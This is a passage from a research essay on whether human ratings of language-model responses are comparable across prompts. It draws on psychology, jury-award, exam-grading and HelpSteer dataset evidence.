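Raters also have to start scoring before they know the full range of items. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, isolated this problem by having online workers judge the sizes of circles, a task that leaves little room for differences of taste. The workers saw the circles one at a time and placed each in one of ten size bands, from the smallest tenth of the whole set to the largest. They couldn't go back, and they earned more for accurate answers.

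In the first experiment, 240 workers saw five circles in every possible order. Scores for circles shown first were bunched together, and later scores spread out as the workers learned the range. Appearing first therefore lowered the largest circle's score and raised the smallest's.

In the second, two groups of 25 workers finished with the same five large circles. Workers who had started with five small circles rated the large ones 8.99 out of 10 on average, while those who had already seen the large ones once rated them 6.78. Some difference was expected because the task was to judge size relative to the whole set, which made the correct averages about 8 and 5.5. A rater who follows a written definition of "helpful" has no such instruction. The result therefore shows how readily people adopt a relative scale when asked to, but is weaker evidence of whether they do so unasked.

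In the third experiment, 50 workers saw circles in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, where 1 is the smallest. Afterwards, 25 of them correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that implied the opposite.

Even careful raters can make such mistakes. Wang and Pananjady prove that if every order is equally likely, the strategy that minimizes squared error gives the t-th item a score of r/(t + 1), where r is its rank among the items so far. The first circle then gets 1/2, and the last, which is larger, gets 2/6. They also prove that with four or more items, any rule that uses only an item's position and its rank so far, and gives higher scores to higher ranks, will misorder some pair in at least one sequence.

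### A reference answer worth 100

Giving raters an anchor, a reference point that fixes a position on the scale, could avoid this slow start. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested an anchor in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, with 77 workers who judged 50 sets of chatbot replies. The workers could use any number they liked to rate readability and coherence. About half also saw a reference reply and were told it was worth 100.

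The anchor pulled scores towards 100. When both questions were on one screen, the average score was 72.94 with the anchor and 58.92 without it. When each question had its own screen, the averages were 69.02 and 61.25. Workers saw the number and the reference reply together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Agreement mostly improved as well. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the anchor raised agreement on readability from 0.74 to 0.92 and on coherence from 0.76 to 0.86 on the shared screen. On separate screens, agreement on coherence rose from 0.15 to 0.73, while agreement on readability fell from 0.87 to 0.84. Some of this improvement is expected, since people who invent their own numbers have no common unit without an anchor.

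But agreement about one conversation doesn't make scores comparable across conversations. The reference was a real Reddit reply, and its score was set at 100 whether it was witty or dull. A chatbot that matched a witty reference in one conversation and a dull one in another would score 100 both times, for replies of quite different quality. The anchor would then create its own prompt offset, and adding raters would not remove it because every rater sees the same reference.

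### How much do scores drift?

Over a longer session, the measured changes are often small. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 44,550 judgments of whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The tweets appeared in random order in batches of 50, so later ones should have been no milder than earlier ones. Yet annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

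The arrangement of the questions on the screen mattered more. At the start of a batch, the estimated share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 28 to 35 per cent across five layouts. Beck and colleagues suspect that tiredness or boredom caused the decline over the batch, but all the annotators of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of tiredness from that of contrast between successive tweets.

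The scores a person gives the same texts can change a great deal over months. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. Their old and new scores correlated at 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. One annotator described a contrast effect, in which they began to look for signs of objectivity after several subjective texts in a row and probably scored the next texts too low.

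These correlations understate how reliable the annotators were. Gailit and colleagues had chosen 220 of the 250 texts because the original scores disagreed sharply, so the sample contained many difficult texts and many first scores that were flukes. That selection probably also explains much of why the two annotators' new scores agreed better with each other (0.68) than with each annotator's own earlier scores.

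Annotators' standards can drift in different directions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. When some early items reappeared later in disguised form, one annotator gave them the same label 76 per cent of the time and the other 84 per cent. Between the main set of recent papers and a later set, the share of uses marked annoying rose from 11.5 to 17.9 per cent for the first annotator and fell from 8.3 to 5.0 per cent for the second. The average of the two rose only from about 10 to 11 per cent, though the two sets were different samples.

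### What random order averages out

Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that when items come in random order, drift raises or lowers the rates for all groups of items alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than the rates themselves. The same is true of prompts. If each rater sees the responses in a separate random order, every response has the same chance of coming early or late, and of following a good response or a bad one. Drift and the influence of neighbouring responses then become noise, which shrinks as more people rate each response.

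To average out order effects, raters need to see the items in different orders. In the translation data, all workers saw a batch in the same order. With one score per sentence, sentences that followed a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one, and averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12. Averaging is also impossible when a dataset has only one rating per response. If a rater scores all the responses to a prompt in a row, the rater's mood at the time affects all of those scores and shifts the prompt's average.

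Randomizing the order of items in a session doesn't change which items are in it. Suppose one session contains only poems, of qualities 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and another contains only medical answers, of qualities 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Range-frequency theory predicts a score of 0.71 for the poem of quality 6 and 0.25 for the medical answer of the same quality, however each session is shuffled. If all ten items are in one session and the rater treats them as a single set, both score about 0.54. A rater who compares poems only with other poems will still use two scales in a mixed session.

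Shuffling and mixing don't remove a bias that is tied to the prompt. The reference reply worth 100 is one example. Another is a prompt whose responses always appear together, because a mediocre response shown with three terrible ones looks good to every rater.

The length of a session can also change the scores. Under the r/(t + 1) rule, the best item in a session of five scores 0.71 on average over all possible orders, and the best in a session of fifty scores 0.93. Short sessions therefore produce a narrower range of scores, and a developer who pooled them with long ones would be combining scores on different scales.

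When scores are pooled over sessions, the level and unit of the scale can thus both differ between sessions, so that neither is comparable. A common correction is to subtract each worker's average score and divide by the spread of their scores, as Mathur and colleagues did with the translation ratings. This works when the differences between raters are lasting and the raters have judged similar material. If one worker had judged only poems and another only medical answers, the correction would give both sets an average of zero, even if the medical answers were much better.

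### Why comparisons are less exposed

In a same-prompt comparison, the annotator judges both responses at the same time and in the same context. A harsh mood or a run of excellent answers beforehand may lower the score each response would have received, but an equal drop in both doesn't change the difference between them. If the context spreads scores out or bunches them together, the better response still ranks higher.

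A second experiment by Mellers and Birnbaum supports this. They gave each of 80 students one of the same two sheets of dot patterns. About half judged the difference in darkness between pairs of patterns, and the rest judged the ratio. Students with the lighter sheet and students with the darker one largely agreed about which differences and ratios were larger. If the other patterns on a sheet had changed how dark each one looked, the students should have disagreed, as the earlier ratings did. The context seems to have changed how students turned an impression into a number, but not the impression itself. Similarly, workers could remember which circle was larger after scoring it lower.

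Some evidence suggests the division is not so clean. A 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports that the perceived similarity of colours changed when 90 per cent of them came from one category, even though participants did not have to categorise them.

Order also affects choices between two options. In the data of Mathur and colleagues, answers depended most on the previous answer when people chose which of two events happened first. Randomly placing the two responses on the screen keeps this dependence from favouring either one, but the dependence still adds noise, which shrinks the reward gaps estimated with a Bradley–Terry model.

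This protection may be much weaker when people compare unlike things. In a third experiment, Mellers and Birnbaum asked students to compare the darkness of dot patterns with the size of circles, and this time the other dot patterns did affect the underlying values. They proposed that people first place each item among others of its own kind and then compare the two positions, as when someone asks whether a punishment fits a crime. An annotator who did this with a poem and a medical answer would prefer whichever ranked higher among its own kind, so having read a dozen bad poems earlier would raise the poem's standing. The annotators in the study by Bansal and colleagues compared summaries with summaries and dialogues with dialogues, which is more like comparing dot patterns with each other.

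## Do people apply one standard to different kinds of task?

People may also compare an item with others of its kind when they judge it alone. For example, an annotator scoring a single medical answer may compare it with medical answers they remember, whatever else is in the session.

### Judged alone and side by side

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and priced each, while others saw and priced only one. Their average offers were:

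| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | $19 | $27 |
| Alone | $24 | $20 |

Students who saw two dictionaries side by side offered $8 more for the larger one, but students who saw only the larger dictionary offered $4 less than students who saw only the smaller one. The $4 difference is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was highly significant.

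Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so those who saw one dictionary priced it mainly by its cover. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries.

To test this, Hsee changed what people knew. Another 202 students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003 per cent, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01 per cent. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

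| | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, range unknown | $228 | $204 |
| Alone, range unknown | $212 | $256 |
| Side by side, range known | $222 | $186 |
| Alone, range known | $222 | $177 |

One sentence about the range made the reversal disappear. Showing raters the range of quality among answers to a prompt might have a similar effect, at least for traits that are hard to judge from one answer.

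Knowing the range also changes how far apart people's ratings are. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10, given her mark in an invented exam. When students knew nothing else about the exam's marks, an applicant with 1,400 averaged 5.84 and one with 1,100 averaged 5.13. When they knew that 1,400 was the best mark and 1,100 the worst, the averages were 8.30 and 3.04, so the same 300-mark difference changed the average rating by about seven times as much.

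A rater who knows chili but not tax law may judge answers about both on the same afternoon. The rater would use the whole scale for the chili recipes but score the tax answers near the middle, whatever their quality. A reward model trained on these ratings would score good tax answers below good recipes and give little extra reward for improving a tax answer.

When people judge an item alone, adding something good to it can even lower its score. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one of two dinner sets valued 24 intact pieces more than 31 intact pieces with a few broken ones, although the larger set included the same 24. People who saw both sets preferred the larger. Similarly, a rater might score a long answer with a few mistakes below a shorter, faultless one, even if the long answer contained everything in the short one. The parallel is imperfect because people can easily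 see which plates are broken and discard them, but a reader may not be able to tell which sentences are false.

These reversals involve two things of the same kind, but Hsee also describes earlier work by Julie Irwin and others on things of different kinds. People offered more for cleaner air in Denver than for a better video recorder when they priced them together, but less when they priced each alone. Air and video recorders share no attributes, so a side-by-side comparison of attributes, like the one of entries and covers, can't explain this reversal.

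### Punishing an injury and a fraud

*Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) studied the same problem with legal cases. Its participants were 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas. In one case, a childproof safety cap failed and a child needed hospital treatment. In another, a company sold repainted cars as new. The defendant was always a large company that already owed the victim $500,000 in compensation. Participants had to decide on punitive damages, an extra payment meant as punishment.

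Each participant first judged either an injury case or a financial case alone. They then read a case of the other kind, said whether that defendant deserved more, less or the same punishment, and judged it too. The median award, averaged over three injury cases, was $1 million when people judged the injury case alone and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Awards in the financial cases didn't change significantly.

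Sunstein and colleagues explain this by what they call category-bound thinking. People say that an eagle is large and a cabin is small because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Likewise, someone who reads about a badly burned child thinks of other injuries, not of ruined reputations or a fall in the number of dolphins. People judge each kind of harm by its own standard, so their judgments don't reflect that physical injury is generally worse than financial loss until a comparison brings this to mind.

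When people call an eagle large and a cabin small, they are only following a convention of language and don't believe that the eagle is bigger. But a dollar should mean the same in every case, and dollar awards still shifted in the same way as punishment ratings on a scale from 0 to 8. Sunstein and colleagues infer that the outrage itself depends on the category. If they are right, asking annotators for a more concrete number would not necessarily remove the problem.

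The study also separates this effect from another source of inconsistency. In earlier work on 28 injury scenarios, a simple formula had predicted awards well:

award in dollars = outrageousness of the behaviour × severity of the harm × translation factor

People have little basis for choosing the translation factor, which turns a wish to punish into money. Two jurors can agree that one case is five times as bad as another, yet one might award $10 million and $2 million while the other awards $40 million and $8 million. Sunstein (2024) recalls in *The outrage heuristic* that groups of six or twelve agreed closely when they rated outrage from 0 to 6, but that groups with a rating of 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

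Adding more raters averages out differences in the translation factor but not category-bound thinking, because people tend to think of the same comparison cases. Raters could therefore agree almost perfectly about every poem and every medical answer while judging the two kinds by different standards.

### The legal replies

The *Stanford Law Review* published the article in 2002 with three replies. In one of them, *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells (2002) accepted the experimental results but doubted that real awards were as incoherent, because punitive awards are rare, mostly follow intentional wrongdoing, and rise with compensation. They also looked for the effect in court records. If it occurred in court, juries, who see one case, would set punitive damages at about the same multiple of compensation for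 injuries as for other harms, while judges, who see many kinds of case, would use a higher multiple for injuries. The records showed both patterns, though they considered the support modest.

In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues answered that predictable awards can still be incoherent. Compensation is typically larger for commercial fraud than for personal injury. If juries base punishment on compensation, they will predictably punish fraud more, even when most people would find the injury more outrageous. Ratings of language-model responses could have the same fault, since raters may consistently score responses to one kind of prompt too high.

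Cary Coglianese, in the second reply, pointed out that two penalties can look inconsistent and still make sense, for instance if the government enforces one law more often than the other. Different standards for different prompts can be defensible for similar reasons. For example, an annotator may hold medical advice to a higher standard than a birthday poem because they have considered carefully what can go wrong.

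Kelman (2002), in *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, objected more fundamentally that judging within a category is not a mistake. After the attacks of September 11, a child's cheating at school or a garage's inflated bill could seem trivial. Kelman called this reaction a temporary madness and denied that it was more rational than the usual anger. Parents have good reason to compare a child's cheating with other things children do. Sunstein and colleagues replied that they had never claimed comparing across categories was always better.

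Kelman's objection is strongest when annotators judge fit, or how well a response answers its prompt, because the stakes of the task are then irrelevant. Comparing a response with others of its kind is slightly different, though, because the score then depends on how good the others were. Category-bound scoring can therefore distort judgments of fit as well as worth.

### Tall for a woman

The social psychologist Monica Biernat has studied how people change standards when they judge members of different groups. According to her lab's description of this "shifting standards" model, a person who expects women to be less aggressive than men may call a woman "very aggressive" for behaviour that would seem unremarkable in a man, so the same word can reflect different standards.

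Biernat and colleagues detect such a shift by comparing two kinds of scale. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, calls them "slippery" scales, whose units people can redefine for each group, and "common rule" scales, whose units keep one meaning. In research described by SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people judged women and men equally "tall" but judged the men taller in feet. Someone who had only the "tall" judgments would see no sex difference in height.

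The error can also reverse the order of two groups, as well as make them look equal. In a later test of the model, *Socioeconomic status is not judged equally*, respondents gave Black people higher subjective ratings of socioeconomic status than White people. The model predicts this pattern if respondents expected Black people to have lower status and judged them against that expectation.

The same method would work on responses. Raters could score the accuracy of medical and history answers from 0 to 4, then count the false statements in each. If the two sets received the same average score but one had twice as many errors per page, the raters would probably be using different standards. However, a simple count ignores how serious each error is, and one wrong dose in a medical answer matters more than five wrong dates in a history answer.

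Judgments on a common-rule scale are comparable but not necessarily correct. Biernat's model predicts that stereotypes will show up more clearly in objective units, because people can't adjust those units in a way that hides them. Someone who wrongly believes that women have less verbal ability might rate a man and a woman both as "good" and still estimate a lower test score for the woman.

In the jury experiment, people's standard for dollar amounts shifted, even though dollars look like a common-rule scale. This is probably because no measurement can settle how many dollars of punishment a company deserves, the way a tape measure can settle how many feet tall someone is. Overall helpfulness is more like punishment than height in this respect.

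### Do examiners allow for a hard paper?

School examiners have long had to apply one standard to work on different tasks. A grade should mean the same each year even though the questions change, so the examiners who set grade boundaries (awarders) must lower the boundary when a paper is harder. Awarders are subject specialists who see many scripts, so they should be better placed than most annotators to apply a consistent standard.

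Good and Cresswell (1988), in *Grade awarding judgements in differentiated examinations*, studied examinations with easier and harder components. Teams of awarders mostly agreed with each other on the examination as a whole, but a larger share of candidates generally reached each grade boundary on the easy components than on the hard ones. Scharaschkin (2018), of the English exam board AQA, describes the "Good & Cresswell effect" as a tendency to compensate too little for differences in difficulty.

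The direction of the error is clear. Suppose equally able candidates score d marks lower on the hard paper. A fair boundary would also be d marks lower, but awarders lower it by only λd, where λ is between 0 and 1. The boundary on the hard paper is then too high by:

(1 − λ)d

To take invented figures, if d is 15 marks and awarders allow for 60 per cent of it, they lower the boundary by 9 marks, and candidates on the hard paper need 6 more marks than they should. In *Placing candidates who take differentiated papers on a common grade scale* (1988), Good and Cresswell found that grading versions separately, without first adjusting marks for difficulty, changed the grades of a substantial proportion of candidates.

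Whether annotators should make the same allowance for difficulty depends on how their ratings will be used. A grade measures the candidate, so a weak answer to a very hard question can deserve a high grade. But a reward for fit measures the response, and a wrong proof is a bad response however hard the theorem is. Developers face the examiners' problem when they rank language models by average scores on different prompts, because they want to assess the model behind the responses.

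Exam boards have also tried comparative judgement, in which experts choose the better of two scripts and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. The scripts can come from different exam papers, so the task is similar to comparing responses to different prompts. *Does comparative judgement of scripts* describes the main worry, that experts will be more impressed by a high mark on an easy paper than by an equivalent lower mark on a hard one. A 2020 experiment with English literature suggested that this does not always happen, but at the time nobody had published a direct test for mathematics or science.

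Whether people can apply one standard to different tasks may depend on the subject. Essays on two novels show similar skills even if one question is harder, but a page of correct simple algebra looks very different from a half-finished hard proof. An expert has to know how hard the proof was to see that the candidate who attempted it may be the better mathematician.

If experts do make this error, the choices themselves won't reveal it. Let q be the true standard of a script, and suppose every judge adds the same bonus δ to scripts from the easy paper. The chance of preferring easy-paper script i to hard-paper script j is then:

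P(i preferred to j) = σ(q_i + δ − q_j)

A Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly by giving each easy-paper script a score of q + δ. Choices can therefore pass the test for cycles proposed earlier, and so fit one scale, even when that scale puts the two papers at the wrong levels.

Comparing different subjects is harder still, since nobody can easily say whether an essay on Hamlet is better than an answer on electromagnetism. British exam boards therefore compared the results of candidates who took both subjects. According to Scharaschkin, boards using this "subject pairs" method expected the same people to get similar results in each. In 2008, Robert Coe and colleagues at Durham University compared several such statistical methods and found that the sciences were among the hardest A-levels, and that the hardest and easiest subjects differed by more than a grade.

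Such a difference doesn't prove that examiners were too strict in physics, because the same students may have had better teachers in another subject or worked harder at it. In 2018 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, decided against adjusting A-level grades in the sciences and the main modern languages. A year later it decided to bring grading in GCSE French and German into line with Spanish. A common standard is easier to defend between languages, where candidates do the same kinds of task, than between a language and physics.

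### Learning values in separate contexts

People also use different standards for plain numbers of points, which leave less room for dispute about the right answer than punishments and essays do. In experiments published in 2021, Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri had 800 people learn by trial and error which of two symbols earned more points. The prize was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The better symbol in each pair gave the prize 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. Later, participants had to choose between symbols from different pairs.

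A simple model of range adaptation divides each payment by the largest payment in its pair:

| Symbol | Average points | Average after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Better symbol, 10-point pair | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Worse symbol, 10-point pair | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Better symbol, 1-point pair | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worse symbol, 1-point pair | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When participants chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, they more often picked the 1-point symbol, although it earned less than a third as many points on average. They had learned which symbol was better in each pair and kept relying on that ranking when it was misleading. The effect was stronger when the researchers made the learning task easier, so confusion alone doesn't explain it.

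An earlier experiment by Palminteri and other colleagues (2015) found something similar with gains and losses. People came to prefer a symbol that sometimes lost money to one that sometimes won money if the losing symbol had been the better of its pair and the winning symbol the worse of its pair.

This suggests that what annotators learn from seeing each kind of response separately still affects their choices when they compare two kinds side by side. But the participants saw only symbols and had to remember the points. Annotators can reread both responses before choosing, which should weaken the effect.

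### Matching across kinds

Older experiments give a more hopeful picture. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed that the strength of a sensation is a power of the physical intensity, k·Iⁿ, with a different exponent n for each sense. People's numerical estimates gave an exponent of about 0.6 for the loudness of a tone and 1.7 for the force of a handgrip. Stevens then dropped the numbers and asked people to squeeze a handle until the effort felt as strong as the tone was loud. If G is the force, L is the sound pressure and the two sensations are equal:

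k_G · G^1.7 = k_L · L^0.6, so G = (k_L / k_G)^(1/1.7) · L^0.35

The exponent of 0.35 was predicted from two separate experiments, and the squeezes matched it closely. Psychologists call this method cross-modality matching. People can evidently relate quantities as different as sound and effort in an orderly way, so the difference between a poem and a medical answer doesn't by itself make comparing them hopeless.

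But the prediction is about how grip changes with sound. Doubling the sound pressure should raise the grip by about 27 per cent. The grip that matches a given sound depends on the constants k_L and k_G, which could change with the range of tones and grips a person has experienced. The result is therefore closer to unit comparability than to level comparability. In Mellers and Birnbaum's comparison of dots with circles, the other patterns did affect the judgment, which is a reason to doubt that the levels stay fixed.

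Another argument for a common scale is that people choose between very different things, such as a holiday and a new sofa, and seem to need some shared measure to do it. In 2012, the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed brain-imaging studies in which activity in one region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rose with the value people placed on different rewards, including food and money. They took this as evidence that the brain values different rewards on a common scale, or "common currency".

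Even if the brain values different things on a common scale, that scale may change with context. In 2009 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported that neurons tracking the value of juice in monkeys became less sensitive when the range of values on offer was wider. These studies also measure what something is worth to the chooser, whereas an annotator has to judge how good a medical answer is for someone else, and might personally enjoy a poem much more.

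### Does a side-by-side comparison repair the judgment?

People have more information when they judge two options together than when they judge one alone. In the dictionary experiment, the joint judgment seems to be the right one, because the number of entries matters and students who saw only one dictionary couldn't judge it. But Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either way of judging is reliable. In a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2018), he argues that judging alone can hide a characteristic that matters, while judging together can give too much weight to one that doesn't. The two CD players are an example of the second risk, because their distortion figures are easy to compare but few buyers know whether they could hear the difference.

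When people compare items of different kinds, the difference they notice most is often the kind itself. Sunstein and colleagues think this raised the awards for injuries, and they regard the change as an improvement because people do think bodily harm is worse than financial loss. For annotators, the same effect is an improvement only if they are meant to judge a response's worth. If they are meant to judge how well each response answers its prompt, they may find it hard to choose a clever poem over a flawed but serious answer about painkillers, even though the poem does this better.

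The choice of comparison item can also affect the judgment. Sunstein and colleagues advise against simply showing juries cases from other categories, partly because lawyers could pick a category that drove the award up or down. A developer who pairs every medical answer with a poem could skew the ratings in the same way without meaning to. Pairing some of the medical answers with tax guides and others with computer code would help reveal this. If annotators are using one scale, the answers' estimated quality should stay the same whatever they are paired with.

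Some rankings across kinds would probably stay the same whatever each item was compared with. Sunstein and colleagues expect wide agreement that murder is worse than assault and that assault is worse than libel, but less agreement on individual cases from different categories than on cases within one. Bansal and colleagues' annotators also agreed less when they compared summaries of different posts. Level comparability therefore looks defensible for large differences in quality when annotators know which sense of "better" to use. When two competent responses are of different kinds, separate ratings probably won't reflect the importance of the task, but side-by-side choices probably will, even when the developer wants to know only how well each response answers its prompt.

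## Do ratings in language-model datasets share a scale?

Absolute ratings use the same few numbers for every response, but they are comparable across prompts only if raters use those numbers as a common scale. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) write in *HelpSteer2*, the paper behind NVIDIA's second HelpSteer dataset, that when a reward model is trained on ratings rather than preferences, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is better than one that scores 2 on another. Their claim depends on the same condition, because the model learns from the raters how high to score responses to each prompt.

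The HelpSteer2 guidelines specify which sense of "better" raters should apply. A response earns 4 for helpfulness if it is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", so the rating measures how well the response fits the prompt rather than how much it is worth. In one of the guidelines' examples, the user asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4, while a full sentence saying the same thing gets 3. In another, the user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, with a plus sign before each item. A list of twenty suggestions that uses dashes and breaks off in the middle of the last one also gets 3. Both 3s are reasonable as judgments of fit, but the eczema list is surely worth more than the sentence about the song.

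### What goes into a rating

To find out whether raters apply such guidelines in the same way to every prompt, we need to know where the variation in their ratings comes from. Suppose the average rating in a dataset is 2.8, and a rater gives 2 to an answer about a tax form. That 2 might break down as follows:

| Component | What it might reflect | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | | 2.8 |
| Prompt effect | Models usually answer this prompt badly | −0.6 |
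| Response effect | This answer is better than most answers to the prompt | +0.5 |
| Rater effect | The rater is strict on every prompt | −0.4 |
| Rater-by-prompt effect | The rater used to work in a tax office and is especially strict about tax | −0.2 |
| Noise | The rater is tired | −0.1 |
| Rating | | 2.0 |

Nobody can read these components off a single rating, but with enough ratings we can estimate how much each varies. If a different rater scores each response and the components are independent, then:

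between-prompt share = V(prompt) / [V(prompt) + V(response) + V(rater) + V(rater-by-prompt) + V(noise)]

V is the variance of each component. The share is also the correlation between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. At 0, one response's rating doesn't help to predict the other's, though an estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance. If one person scores all the responses to a prompt, that person's strictness shifts all the scores in the same direction. V(rater) and V(rater-by-prompt) are then added to V(prompt) in the numerator, and the share rises for reasons unrelated to quality.

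A high share therefore doesn't prove that the ratings have a common scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated a share of 0.49 for votes on replies to Reddit posts, using the logarithm of the vote count. It fell to 0.39 when they adjusted for each post's exposure. A low share doesn't rule out a common scale either, because a dataset might contain equally good responses to every prompt.

### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

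Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated the share for helpfulness ratings in the two HelpSteer datasets. In the first, it was 0.26 on the validation prompts and 0.24 on the much larger training set. In the second, it was −0.01 on the validation prompts and 0.02 on the training set. The last figure is based on about 10,000 prompts and has a 95 per cent interval of −0.01 to 0.04, so sampling error does not explain the difference between the datasets.

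Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, describe how they built the first dataset. The second has the same 0-to-4 scale and comes from largely the same team, but the two differ in many other ways:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Single requests, about half from contractors and half from templates, many with a long text to work on | Over 95% from real ChatGPT users, about 29% with several turns |
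| Responses per prompt | Four | Two |
| Source of responses | One model with 43 billion parameters | Two different sources per prompt, from a pool of NVIDIA models, Mixtral and human writers |
| Raters per response | One | Three to five, of whom the three closest count |
| Presentation | Each response "independently" of the others | Both responses, one after the other |
| Number of annotators | About 200 | About 1,000 |
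| Average helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 |
| Standard deviation | 0.98 | 1.27 |

Noise can't explain the contrast. HelpSteer has only one rater per response, so its ratings should be noisier, which would lower its share. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski corrected for this with several estimates of a single rater's reliability, HelpSteer's share rose to between 0.32 and 0.55, while HelpSteer2's stayed at about zero. The longer conversations in HelpSteer2 don't explain the contrast either, since the share among its single-turn training prompts is 0.01.

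The wording of the scale is also an unlikely cause, since the two sets of guidelines describe the five levels of helpfulness in almost identical terms. But raters learn from more than the guidelines. During the HelpSteer2 project, NVIDIA and its contractor Scale AI kept clarifying awkward cases, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Some of those clarifications may have changed how raters treated hard prompts.

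### Different responses or relative scoring?

Whether the responses come from one model or several probably matters more. Four responses from one model tend to share its weaknesses. If the model misreads a request, all four may be poor, and the calculation counts this as a prompt effect. When the two responses come from different models, one may misread the request while the other doesn't, so the same weakness is counted as a difference between responses.

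Mixing sources also spreads the responses out. The variance of the ratings is about 0.96 in HelpSteer and 1.61 in HelpSteer2. The prompts' share of 0.24 in HelpSteer amounts to a variance of about 0.23. If prompts had contributed the same variance in HelpSteer2, their share would have been 0.14. The wider spread of responses can therefore explain nearly half of the drop. The rest would require smaller prompt effects, which are possible because the prompts were different and fewer prompts are hard for stronger models.

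Another possibility is that HelpSteer2's raters scored the two responses to each prompt relative to each other. Wang and colleagues explain that NVIDIA had them rate the responses in sequence partly so that a much better response would get a much higher score. This makes the difference between the two scores more reliable, but it may make each score a less reliable measure of absolute quality. Raters who want to mark a clear difference may give the better response a 4 and the worse one a 2, regardless of how good the pair is overall.

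It wouldn't take much of this to remove the prompt effect. With two responses per prompt, the share is:

(V(average) − V(half-gap)) / (V(average) + V(half-gap))

V(average) is the variance of the pair's average rating, and V(half-gap) is the variance of half the difference between the two ratings. If the total variance is 1 and the share is 0.25, V(average) is 0.625 and V(half-gap) is 0.375. If raters then stretched every gap by 29 per cent without changing the averages, V(half-gap) would also be 0.625 and the share would drop to zero. If they scored in a wholly relative way, every pair would have the same average and the share would be −1, so a share of 0.25 rules that out.

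The same people rated both responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt, so any strictness they had should have moved the two ratings in the same direction and raised the share. Something offset that effect, which counts in favour of relative scoring. But the retained raters agreed closely, which suggests the effect was weak to begin with.

The word "independently" may also not mean that HelpSteer's annotators saw each response separately. The guidelines told them to expect "a variable number of outputs" for a prompt, so some may have seen several together. If one person scored all four responses to a prompt, part of the 0.26 would reflect the rater rather than the prompt.

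The data do not separate these explanations. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski likewise say they do not separate the effects of the source of the responses, the raters and the rating procedure, all of which changed at once. A direct test would be to take a few hundred HelpSteer2 pairs, show some raters both responses and others only one, and compare the shares. Until somebody does this, HelpSteer2's ratings are weak support for the claim that a response rated 4 on one prompt is better than a response rated 2 on another, since the 4 may partly mean "the better of these two".

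### When ratings and choices disagree

In 2023, Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover reported that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct choices between responses about 60 per cent of the time, for both human and AI annotators. If ratings and choices both reflect one underlying judgment of quality, the response with the higher rating should also win a direct comparison.

Later data from NVIDIA look much better. For Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated both responses to a prompt and then chose between them, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". They could not call the responses equal. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the final preference at 0.90. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted the 6,667 training pairs that had a clear preference and met their other criteria:

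| Rating of the preferred response | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other's | 5,494 | 82.4% |
| Equal | 1,052 | 15.8% |
| Lower | 121 | 1.8% |

So outright contradictions were rare, and nearly all the mismatches were ties. Of all pairs with equal ratings, 45.5 per cent still had a consistent preference for one response. On a five-level scale, two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is better. Counting ties as disagreements therefore gives a much higher disagreement rate.

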